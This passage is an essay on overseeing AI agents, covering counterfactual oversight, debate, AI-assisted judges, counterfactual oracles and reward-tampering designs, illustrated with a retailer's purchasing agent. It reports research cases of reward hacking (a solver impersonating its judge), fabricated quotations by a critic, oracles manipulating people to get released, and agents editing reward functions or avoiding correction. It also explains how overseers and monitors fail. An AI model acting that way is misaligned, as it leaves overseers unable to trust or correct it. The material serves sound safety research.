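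*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies the same arithmetic to punishment. If a check catches a forbidden action only once in 1,000 times, a penalty of more than 1,000 times the gain means the agent loses on average by taking the action. The post credits the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be.

### Ratings that arrive later

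Another way to consult an overseer rarely is to let the overseer choose when to give feedback. Christiano sketches this in the original essay on approval-directed agents (also on Arbital), for an agent that can only learn from examples. Arthur keeps a model of what he observes and of the approval each action would get at each time. He takes the action with the highest expected approval, as before, and then records his next observation. At any point, Hugh may enter a rating for any earlier moment and any action, including one Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates his model. If Hugh never rates a decision, Arthur still acts on his best guess of what Hugh would have entered.

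Suppose a journalist writes about the heater supplier's director six months after the purchase. The buyer could then go back and rate the decision, giving the purchase a 0 and declining it a 1. The second rating is especially useful because the agent would learn from the first only that it was wrong, not what it should have done.

Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks whatever actions will bring it the most future reward. Both would eventually learn that their scores are whatever a human later types in. AIXI would then have a reason to influence what the human types, but Christiano says Arthur wouldn't try to, because he only compares the ratings he expects for his current options. Even so, Christiano wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high, because Arthur's actions affect what Hugh does later, so his prediction depends partly on what he expects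 to do himself.

Retroactive ratings also lose the guarantee that random selection provides. Buyers who choose their own cases will mostly look at purchases that caused complaints or made the news. These aren't a fair sample of what the agent does, and the retailer can't correct for this by weighting because nobody knows how likely any given purchase was to attract attention. A purchase whose harm went unnoticed would probably never get a rating. Retroactive ratings therefore seem better as an addition to the random draw than as a replacement for it.

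### What keeps the rate above zero

Even if a good predictor needs very few reviews, Christiano argues that the retailer should continue some of them to keep reviewers in practice and supply the predictor with data.

He considers the need for practice a very weak requirement. A person who had to step in only once a century would forget what they were supposed to do, but this limits how rarely the person can review decisions, not how rarely each machine can be reviewed. One reviewer could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully examining a few decisions each day, or even each month.

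This may be too optimistic, given the loss of skills that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging when they were learning a new programming library. A buyer who spends four hours investigating a supplier gets far more practice than a clerk who clicks "approve" all day, but a few files a day may still not be enough to maintain their skills.

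Bodkin and colleagues suggest a check on this problem for AI research, where they find people writing fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source projects. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The retailer could similarly ask a buyer to justify a rating without the agent's summary of the file. Since any rating might come up, buyers would have a reason to understand all of them.

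How much data the predictor needs depends on what it already knows. In Christiano's example, a person says "Please be careful with those boxes", and a capable listener can infer that this person would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without seeing any dropped. Similarly, an agent that has read the retailer's policies and the buyers' emails might need few reviews to predict that the buyers would refuse a supplier with a history of forced labor. A weaker system would have to see many such refusals, but several agents can share the same reviews, so the number of reviews per agent can still be low.

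When the agent makes a mistake, a low rate of feedback delays the correction. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that with feedback on 1 percent of decisions, an agent makes 99 bad decisions on average before one gets a bad rating. With feedback on 0.001 percent, it makes about 100,000. At that rate, if the agent misjudged 1,000 purchases a day for the same reason, the buyers would take about 100 days on average to see the first one. Christiano regards this as the biggest reason to review a significant share of decisions.

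The overseer also has to remain available. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano considers an overseer who can only work in the mornings, so the agent must act alone for the rest of the day. One model would invent cases like those the agent will face in the afternoon, while another tried to tell them from real ones. The overseer would rate the invented cases that morning. If the imitations were good enough, the afternoon's real cases would look no different from the ones in training.

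But the scheme needs something that can predict the afternoon well enough to fake it, and that prediction could be harder than the agent's own job. Christiano says the scheme isn't very good, but offers it as evidence that the problem is practical rather than theoretical. For now, the guarantee holds only while the company still has its overseer.

### A careful prediction or a quick answer

Christiano argues that a machine's guess about a person's decision can be better than the person's actual decision, though most people would probably prefer the actual one. Someone who decides in four seconds, or under emotional pressure, often decides differently than they would after a few hours. If an agent predicts the considered answer more accurately than the hurried person does, following the agent brings the company closer to its own judgment. Hurried decisions can leave a lot of room for improvement.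 In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes for each answer and accepted most of the trained model's wrong ones.

Christiano proposes a direct test, which is to record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and see whether the AI or a human working under ordinary conditions better predicts the result. The retailer could run this test with little extra work. Its buyers already reach careful verdicts on the 100 purchases a day that the coin selects, and the agent predicts those verdicts beforehand. The retailer would only need to show the same purchases to ordinary staff for four seconds each, which would take less than seven minutes a day.

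If the staff agreed with the buyers 85 percent of the time and the agent agreed 92 percent of the time, the agent would match the buyers' judgment on about 700,000 more purchases a day. The retailer would also want to know which cases each got wrong, because the staff might be worse on average but better at noticing when something is very odd. It should also give some files to two buyers separately, because no predictor can match the buyers' judgment more closely than the buyers match each other.

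Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to build a dataset for this kind of prediction in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Evans had connected the project, in the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, to an agent that takes whichever action people would most approve of after slow judgment. Because careful ratings are expensive, they planned to collect many quick ratings and fewer slow ones, and use both to predict what people would say after more thought.

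Volunteers judged either whether one quantity was larger than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms) or whether a politician's statement was true. For the quantities, they answered within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise their answer, and then three minutes more. For the political statements, they had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

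The dataset was a poor test. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected, so a system that predicted the quick answer would be close to the slow one. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the algorithms of the time could make little use of differences between questions. These results are weak evidence about whether a current language model could predict a buyer's verdict from a full file. They do suggest that a few extra minutes of thought may not change much, and that a company should measure how much its careful reviewers disagree with its quick ones before paying for the careful ones.

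Christiano says a predictor that fails the test may still be useful because its failures come from poor judgment, not different preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that always overestimates how much the buyers like cheap suppliers will behave exactly like one that prefers cheap suppliers itself.

Christiano says that with a strong predictor, every failure happens either because the agent predicted the overseer wrongly or because the overseer would have made the same mistake. The retailer could find out which by giving the file on a bad purchase to a buyer who hadn't heard how it turned out. This recovers some of the accountability that comes with actual ratings, but it takes four hours for each purchase investigated.

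### Checkpoints, audits and the purchases in between

In 2014 it took some imagination to picture an agent that makes too many decisions for people to approve, but by 2026 governments were writing guidance about such agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

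Both recommend auditing what agents have done and requiring human approval for the most consequential steps. IMDA wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and anything unusual for the agent. It also wants companies to audit the approvals.

An updated version from IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, handles its own IT requests. About 60 percent are easy to reverse, like password resets, and an agent deals with them without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

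The audits at Dayos resemble Christiano's procedure, but they serve to find and correct errors. IMDA doesn't describe the agent as learning to predict the auditor's answers. To get counterfactual oversight, Dayos would have to pick the audited cases at random after the agent had acted, and train the agent on the auditor's ratings. Dayos audits actions after the fact only if it can undo them. The same limit makes sense for Christiano's procedure, since the overseer's answer also arrives too late to stop the action.

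The heaters are an awkward case by that standard. IMDA points out that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as signing a contract does. The purchase would then need human approval, as would most of the other 10 million that day. The retailer would have to set a threshold, perhaps at $1 million, and an order for 4,000 space heaters would almost certainly fall below it. The agent's decision would then depend on how well it had learned to predict the buyer.

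## The case for tracking approval after long reflection

On almost every purchase, the agent predicts the result of a review that never happens. Real reviews stop at four hours because the retailer has to pay for them, but an imagined review can take as long as the designers like. So the agent might as well predict the judgment of a reflective overseer, which here means the buyer after four weeks with a research team and a fast computer.

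The first reason to track approval after long reflection is that quick ratings can contain errors the rater would disown. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe biases that probably affect people who rate AI answers. Raters may favor answers that agree with their own opinions, or long answers even when the length adds nothing, especially if they are tired. An agent trained on quick ratings learns these habits along with the rater's values. If the rater would withdraw an approval after an afternoon's thought, it is hard to see why the agent should act on it.

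Christiano points out in his original essay on Arbital that an imaginary Hugh can give this much thought to each of the billions of small decisions Arthur might make in a second. Arthur could also fix a flaw in his own design, or choose a better overseer, if Hugh would approve.

Nobody has to do this extra thinking, provided the agent can predict where it leads. The retailer can check a prediction about four hours of thought by paying for those four hours, but it would have to wait a century to check a prediction about a century of thought.

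### A few hours or a few centuries

For the modest version of the proposal, the Arbital essay assumes a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each possible action, the designers ask the system to predict how Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. They can get a stronger overseer just by rewriting the question. This was a thought experiment in 2014, but anyone can now ask a language model such a question.

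Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had proposed something much more extreme. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying what is good by describing how to find out. According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the designers would write down a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal would be whatever the brain comes up with. The post compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is precise even though nobody can compute it. The AI would have to estimate what the brain would come up with.

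Christiano said this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution. By 2014 he was calling the process "truly outlandish" and preferred to ask what he would say after a few hours at his desk on a normal day. A few hours of thought is much easier to predict and less likely to change what the thinker cares about. It may also be enough, because Hugh only has to rate the next action, while the brain in the 2012 proposal had to evaluate entire futures.

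### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, also by Christiano, builds very long reflection out of pieces short enough for a real person to carry out. It uses a function $J$ that takes a question and returns an answer. A person gets a question $Q$ and a few days to work on it. They can write programs, run experiments, talk to friends, and ask $J$ any other question and get an immediate answer. Christiano writes $R[J]$ for the function that returns whatever the person writes down at the end.

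If $J$ is any good, $R[J]$ should be at least as good, because the person can consult $J$ as often as they like. Considered judgment is a $J$ that this process leaves unchanged:

$$J = R[J]$$

At the retailer, the buyer might ask $J$ whether the heater supplier's director ran the factory or only sat on the board. $J$ returns what the buyer would have concluded after a few days on that question, again with help from $J$. Each answer therefore depends on many others, and together they can involve far more thought than any one person could do.

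Christiano cites Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a $J$ exists. Questions and answers are computer files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each. A randomized $J$ gives every question a probability for each possible answer. The set of all possible $J$s is compact and convex, which roughly means that it includes its own boundary and has no holes or dents. $R$ maps this set to itself. Since the person has time for only finitely many calls, a tiny change in $J$'s probabilities makes only a tiny change in those of $R[J]$, so $R$ is continuous. Brouwer proved that any continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so $R[J] = J$ for some $J$.

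The theorem guarantees very little about that point, as one question about the heaters shows. Suppose $J$ answers "buy" with probability $p$, independently each time someone asks, and the buyer would say "buy" with probability $q$ after investigating without $J$.

| What the buyer does | Chance that the buyer writes "buy" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Asks $J$ and writes the opposite | $1 - p$ | $p = 1/2$ |
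| Asks $J$ and copies the answer | $p$ | Every $p$ |
| Asks $J$ three times and takes the majority | $3p^2 - 2p^3$ | $p = 0$, $1/2$ or $1$ |
| Investigates alone 10 percent of the time, otherwise copies $J$ | $0.1q + 0.9p$ | $p = q$ |

$J$ has to be random because of the contrarian buyer. The process would overturn a firm "buy" or a firm "don't buy", so the fixed point is a coin flip. For the buyer who copies, "always buy" and "never buy" both count as considered judgment, and asking three times doesn't rule out either. Only the buyer who sometimes investigates alone gets a unique answer, which is exactly as good as that investigation.

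To do better, the buyer has to split the question into parts that are easier to get right. Christiano's example is whether White can force a win from a given chess position. The person lists White's moves and asks $J$ about the position after each one. Each of those answers depends on later positions in the same way, down to checkmates that anyone who knows the rules can recognize. As long as games can't go on forever, the answer is unique and correct. It is much less clear that a question about forced labor and second chances can be split this way.

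Christiano also worries about an answer that works like a virus, leading anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever they are working on. Such an answer would also be a fixed point. The person could ask $J$ whether reading an answer might cause a mistake, or run the same check in different ways. But $J$ also answers these checks, so they need to remove errors faster than they add them. Christiano is optimistic about this because the person can examine their own reasoning in enormous detail without using extra resources.

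Christiano is less sure that everyone's considered judgment is worth having. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days to think are different, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" That is plausible, but a smarter person might think that our considered judgment is no better than our first reaction either.

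To approximate $J$ in practice, Christiano again trains a predictor on a small random sample. In 1 percent of cases, the person actually spends a few days on a question, using the predictor in place of $J$. Christiano's first version chose these training questions at random from all possible files. Nearly all such files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999 percent of the time and still fail on every question that makes sense. His second version also trains the predictor to guess which questions will come up, and draws the training questions from those guesses. Perfect predictions would satisfy $J = R[J]$, even though nobody would ever have thought about anything for more than a few days at a time.

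### An overseer who knows too much

An overseer with extra time and hindsight often knows things the agent doesn't. This can make the overseer's ratings a worse guide to action, as in Arbital's bridge example, where the overseer, Hugh, knows whether the bridge will collapse and the agent, Arthur, doesn't.

If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur crosses at a 1 percent risk of collapse and also at 40 percent, where crossing has an expected rating of 0.6 and not crossing has 0.4. These ratings reward him for picking the action most likely to be best, however bad the outcome is if it turns out not to be.

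Ratings that reflect the stakes fix this. Let $D$ be the cost of a detour and $C$ the cost of a collapse, both compared with a safe crossing. Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, $1 - D/C$ to a detour and 0 to a collapse. If the chance of collapse is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cross}] = 1 - p \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{detour}] = 1 - \frac{D}{C}$$

and Arthur takes the detour whenever $p > D/C$. A rating of 0.995 for the detour puts his limit at a risk of 0.5 percent, but it treats a collapse as only 200 times as bad as a detour. If Hugh thinks it is a million times as bad, he has to give the detour 0.999999, which nobody can do on a five-point scale.

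Hugh could also judge Arthur by what Arthur knew at the time. Arthur would then get a low rating for crossing the bridge without knowing that it is safe, even if Hugh knows it will hold. Christiano suggests doing both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

### When the agent knows more

Hugh also needs that understanding when Arthur is better informed than he is, which is the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the problem with an overseer B who gives a rating $B(y)$ to an agent A's action $y$ and wants A to maximize the action's true value $U(y)$. This works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict where the rating is wrong.

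Even if the overseer B is smarter than A, B can fail this test, because A may have had thoughts that B didn't. Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only some of the digits. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solution probably won't match, so B can't tell whether A's digits belong to a valid solution. B could fix this by asking for the whole solution. The problem is harder to fix when B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A can't easily prove that a picture is clean, and B can't tell the clean pictures from the others, so B has to give them all the same rating.

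More time to think doesn't supply missing information. If the agent found the director's name in a company register and left it out of the file, the buyer could reflect on the file for a year without learning it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) points out that earlier theory about whether an AI would let people switch it off made the same optimistic assumption, that people know everything the AI knows.

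B could read A's reasoning, but would then have to understand how A's mind works. Christiano has also suggested rewarding the agent for informative explanations by adding a score for the explanation to the rating of the action. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders finds a problem in cases where a good explanation would lower the action's rating. Suppose the heater purchase is rated 0.9 if the agent leaves out the director and 0.1 if it mentions him, and a good explanation adds 0.2. The agent then scores 0.9 if it leaves him out and 0.3 if it explains the purchase well. A large enough bonus would reverse this, but the agent might then choose actions because they give it a lot to explain.

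### Who decides what "at length" means?

Wei Dai objects that the designers have to specify, or the agent has to learn, what "considered it at length" means. Both require an account of how Hugh would reflect, or how he would want to, and a model of the current Hugh to start from. At the retailer, someone would have to decide whether the buyer thinks alone or with colleagues, whether an AI chooses the reading, and whether the buyer may talk to the director. Two careful people could set these terms differently and get different verdicts on the heaters.

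One answer is that nobody has to define reflection in words. The designers can train a predictor on ratings that people gave after long thought, and if the predictor is slightly off, the agent does somewhat worse work. This is reasonable for four hours of thought, since the retailer gets 100 examples a day, but there are no examples of what anyone concludes after a century. Even for the short version, someone still has to decide what counts as thinking "at length", and the retailer does so when it budgets four hours and an AI summary for its buyers.

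Christiano proposes starting with a modest overseer and strengthening it in steps. The retailer could begin with a buyer who has four hours, then add an AI assistant that searches company registers. Its buyers would compare their verdicts with and without the assistant, and keep it if they thought it improved them. The buyer and assistant together could then judge the next change, such as a week of work by a team. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and each new overseer has better help in choosing the next change. According to the Arbital essay, this requires only that the simple overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognize a real improvement.

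That requirement is quite demanding. A buyer can check that the assistant found a real entry in a real register, but it is much harder to tell whether a week of discussion led by an AI made the buyer wiser or merely persuaded them. Christiano also considers what happens if Hugh accidentally specifies the wrong overseer. If that overseer is rational, it would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and replace it. Christiano isn't very worried, since a botched description of Hugh is unlikely to pick out some other mind as clever as Hugh. This is less reassuring once an AI does much of the overseer's thinking, because the process then already includes another mind.

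He does offer a safeguard for high-stakes decisions. Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he wrongly believes he knows.

### Amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues adopt a very similar ideal. They reason that people could rule out misalignment, in which an AI knowingly does harm its developers didn't intend, if they knew everything the AI "knew" and always endorsed its outputs correctly. Since this is too demanding, they aim for it on one output at a time. Amplified oversight, as they call it, would give feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect.

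This is a reflective overseer with the informed oversight problem solved. Christiano's agent predicts what the ideal judge would say, whereas Shah and colleagues generally keep real people involved and use AI to bring those people's verdicts closer to the ideal. They prefer debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge picks the winner. A lawyer would need a very long time to check an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a complaint about a few lines of it. Debate also suits problems like the cat pictures, because the second AI is rewarded for finding what is wrong.

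In theory, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge who follows only one line of argument settle questions whose full tree of arguments is exponentially larger. This depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. But a dishonest debater might break a claim into many smaller claims, one of them false, without either side knowing which, so the honest debater can only guess where the error is. Shah and colleagues also note that an AI may act on patterns in its data that it can't put into words, and these would never come up in a debate.

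Debate theory usually assumes that one of the two AIs argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, drop this assumption by relying on a developer's ability to save and restore an AI's state. The checker asks a question, rewinds the AI and asks another, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. Their proof covers conclusions that stay the same when a small share of the underlying judgments change. In simplified terms, if a wrong conclusion requires more than 1 percent of those judgments to be false, 110 random checks will find a false one at least two times out of three. The proof wouldn't cover the decision about the heaters, because that depends on one fact about one director.

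### How well debate works so far

Experiments with people give debate moderate support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had a real market. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve.

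These judges were still far from the ideal, since a coin flip would have scored 50 percent. Groups did better, reaching 65.3 percent with a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier than voting, because in groups of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse groups showed the reverse. Results for single AI judges were mixed, with GPT-5.2 rising from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 85.3 to 78.9 percent.

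The debaters in that study had no training in debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers included comments impersonating the judge or the critic. Its ratings kept rising while its accuracy fell.

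Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a solver trained with an answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two. Staying at the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

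The critic was not reliably honest, however. In early tests it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacks earned more reward. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations, though giving the solver a chance to reply helped that judge. These tests were all in mathematics, where a right answer exists, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect on questions of value.

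A stronger AI also makes the judge's job harder. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system improved. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that catching lies isn't enough, because an AI can steer a judge by how it frames entirely true evidence. The agent could tell the buyer that the director left the old firm two years ago, or that he ran it for nine years, and both might be accurate.

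### Giving the judge an AI assistant

A simpler way to approach the ideal is to give the judge an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 factual sentences from chatbot answers. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

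The kind of help made a large difference. When the assistant showed its verdict and confidence along with the evidence, people relied on it too much. Even evidence alone stopped helping as people got better at the task.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried assistance on a wider range of work, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Without help, groups of three were right on 62.5 percent of items and the AI on 65.3 percent. The groups and the AI made different mistakes, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored 78 percent. None of the rules they tested came close to that score on average.

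One kind of assistance offered three possible answers with reasons, and another split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy changed by two points or less. But on the items the AI got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the first kind and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the second. These comparisons did not come from a controlled experiment, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. Still, a retailer that gives its buyers an AI summary of each file should measure how often they catch the agent's mistakes, because their overall accuracy could rise even as they catch fewer mistakes.

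## The case for tracking a hypothetical judgment

When buyers read an AI agent's summary before rating a purchase, the agent influences the rating it will learn from. Giving the buyers a month to reflect doesn't remove this influence, and may add to it if the agent supplies what they read during that month. Some researchers therefore want to train an agent on a judgment that its action could not have influenced.

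Researchers have proposed three ways to get a hypothetical judgment. Designers can score an answer only when no person sees it, ask what people would have wanted if the agent had behaved harmlessly, or collect approval before anyone knows how the action turns out. Most of the experimental evidence concerns approval given in advance.

### An answer that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still change the world because people act on them. If a trusted oracle predicts that a company will fail, investors may pull out and cause the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the opposite, a prediction they can make false by acting on it.

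Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make worst-case assumptions about an AI oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people. But an oracle that gets the same reward whatever it says has no incentive to be accurate either.

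Their solution is to score the oracle only on answers that stay hidden:

1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ to a question about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" $E$ happens. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

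With squared error as the score, the reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left(\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \left(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\right)^2\right)$$

Nobody reads the oracle's answer when $E$ happens, so the oracle can't change the variance or the expected value of $F$. Its best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody sees the prediction. The oracle gets no reward for persuading people to release it.

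Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself. The company then made 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

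That second error is a drawback of the design. An oracle trained on published predictions could be perfectly accurate by predicting 10.5 for the same company, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, but it would be right because its prediction had inflated the profit. The counterfactual oracle correctly describes a situation that usually doesn't occur, so its readers have to allow for their own reaction.

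The design also limits what people can ask. Somebody has to specify the question fully enough for an automated system to score the prediction, and the true answer has to become known even when nobody has read that prediction. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, for example, doctors must test the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might account for this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

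*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so people can read every real answer.

### Rating a purchase without seeing the agent's choice

Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the case was randomly selected for training. Christiano's counterfactual oversight uses the same random selection, but Dai adds that the label, or correct answer, must be produced without any influence from the oracle's output. People producing the label may look at the question but not at the oracle's answer.

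At the retailer, a senior buyer would get the file on the heaters without the agent's recommendation or summary. The buyer would decide whether to buy them, and a simple program would compare that decision with the agent's. The agent couldn't improve its score by arguing well, because the buyer would never read the argument.

This works well for deciding whether to buy, but much less well if the agent has drafted a 40-page supply contract, because the buyer can't rate a contract without reading it. The buyer could write another contract for comparison, but that would train the agent to imitate the buyer and lose any better ideas the agent had. Hiding the current recommendation also doesn't undo the effects of a year of reassuring supplier notes.

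Dai also thinks it is misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call these oracles safe. An oracle might start giving answers that serve a hostile government or AI because it predicts that this government or AI will one day control its training data. An oracle that predicts people imperfectly might imitate something human-like with non-human values.

Dai originally thought reward hacking couldn't happen if only a simple, secure program saw the answer during training. Alex Turner objected that the label still comes from a physical system, which a capable enough oracle might affect. Dai came to agree that the design needs an oracle that acts as though it had no influence over the label, even if it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

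### What the user would have wanted

To deal with the agent's year of supplier notes, the designers have to use a judgment that those notes haven't influenced. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze a way to do this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent works out what its user would have asked for if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that in the real world.

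Their example is a small grid of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function, the rule that scores its results, is faulty at the start and rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the fault. Two other squares let the agent edit the reward function.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. If an agent plans to satisfy its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

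For the third agent, the designers choose a harmless policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, so it can predict that under this policy the user would have made it reward diamonds. It then chooses its real policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(S_t;\, \tilde{\Theta}_t)\right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the real state of the world at time $t$, and $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ is the reward function the user would have given the agent by then under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent gains nothing by editing the real reward function, because its objective doesn't contain that function.

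At the retailer, the harmless policy might be to pass supplier files to the buyer without comment. The agent would then decline the heaters, because a buyer who had not read the agent's notes would refuse them.

Everitt and colleagues show that this agent's only possible reason to influence its real reward function is to learn more about the hypothetical one. Their result assumes that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the world, that changing it reveals nothing about how the world works, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption could fail if, for instance, an agent altered its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate.

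It is usually good for an agent to want more information, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The calculation can also take a lot of compute, and the agent can learn to make it only if people respond to events in the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds.

A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose it buys heaters that catch fire, and the buyer bans the supplier. If the retailer wouldn't have bought those heaters under the harmless policy, there would have been no fire and no ban. The agent would then have no reason to respect the ban, even though this is the kind of correction the retailer most needs it to accept. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent not to resist changes to how it learns its reward function. The retailer could then switch it to following the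 buyer's current instructions. This is sensible, but the agent would again be tracking the actual buyer whenever the buyer's actual and hypothetical judgments disagree.

Everitt and colleagues reason about what an ideal agent would do and leave practical algorithms and tests to future work. Someone would also have to choose the harmless policy. Even passing on files without comment could influence a buyer through the order of the files.

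### Approval before the outcome

Approval in advance is much easier to collect, because a real overseer gives it and only the future is hypothetical. The overseer looks at an action, imagines where it will lead, and rates it before seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues take this approach in their method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_t$ chooses the action $a$ that maximizes its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later:

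$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ lets designers give distant rewards less weight. MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_t, a) + r^{A}(s_t, a)$$

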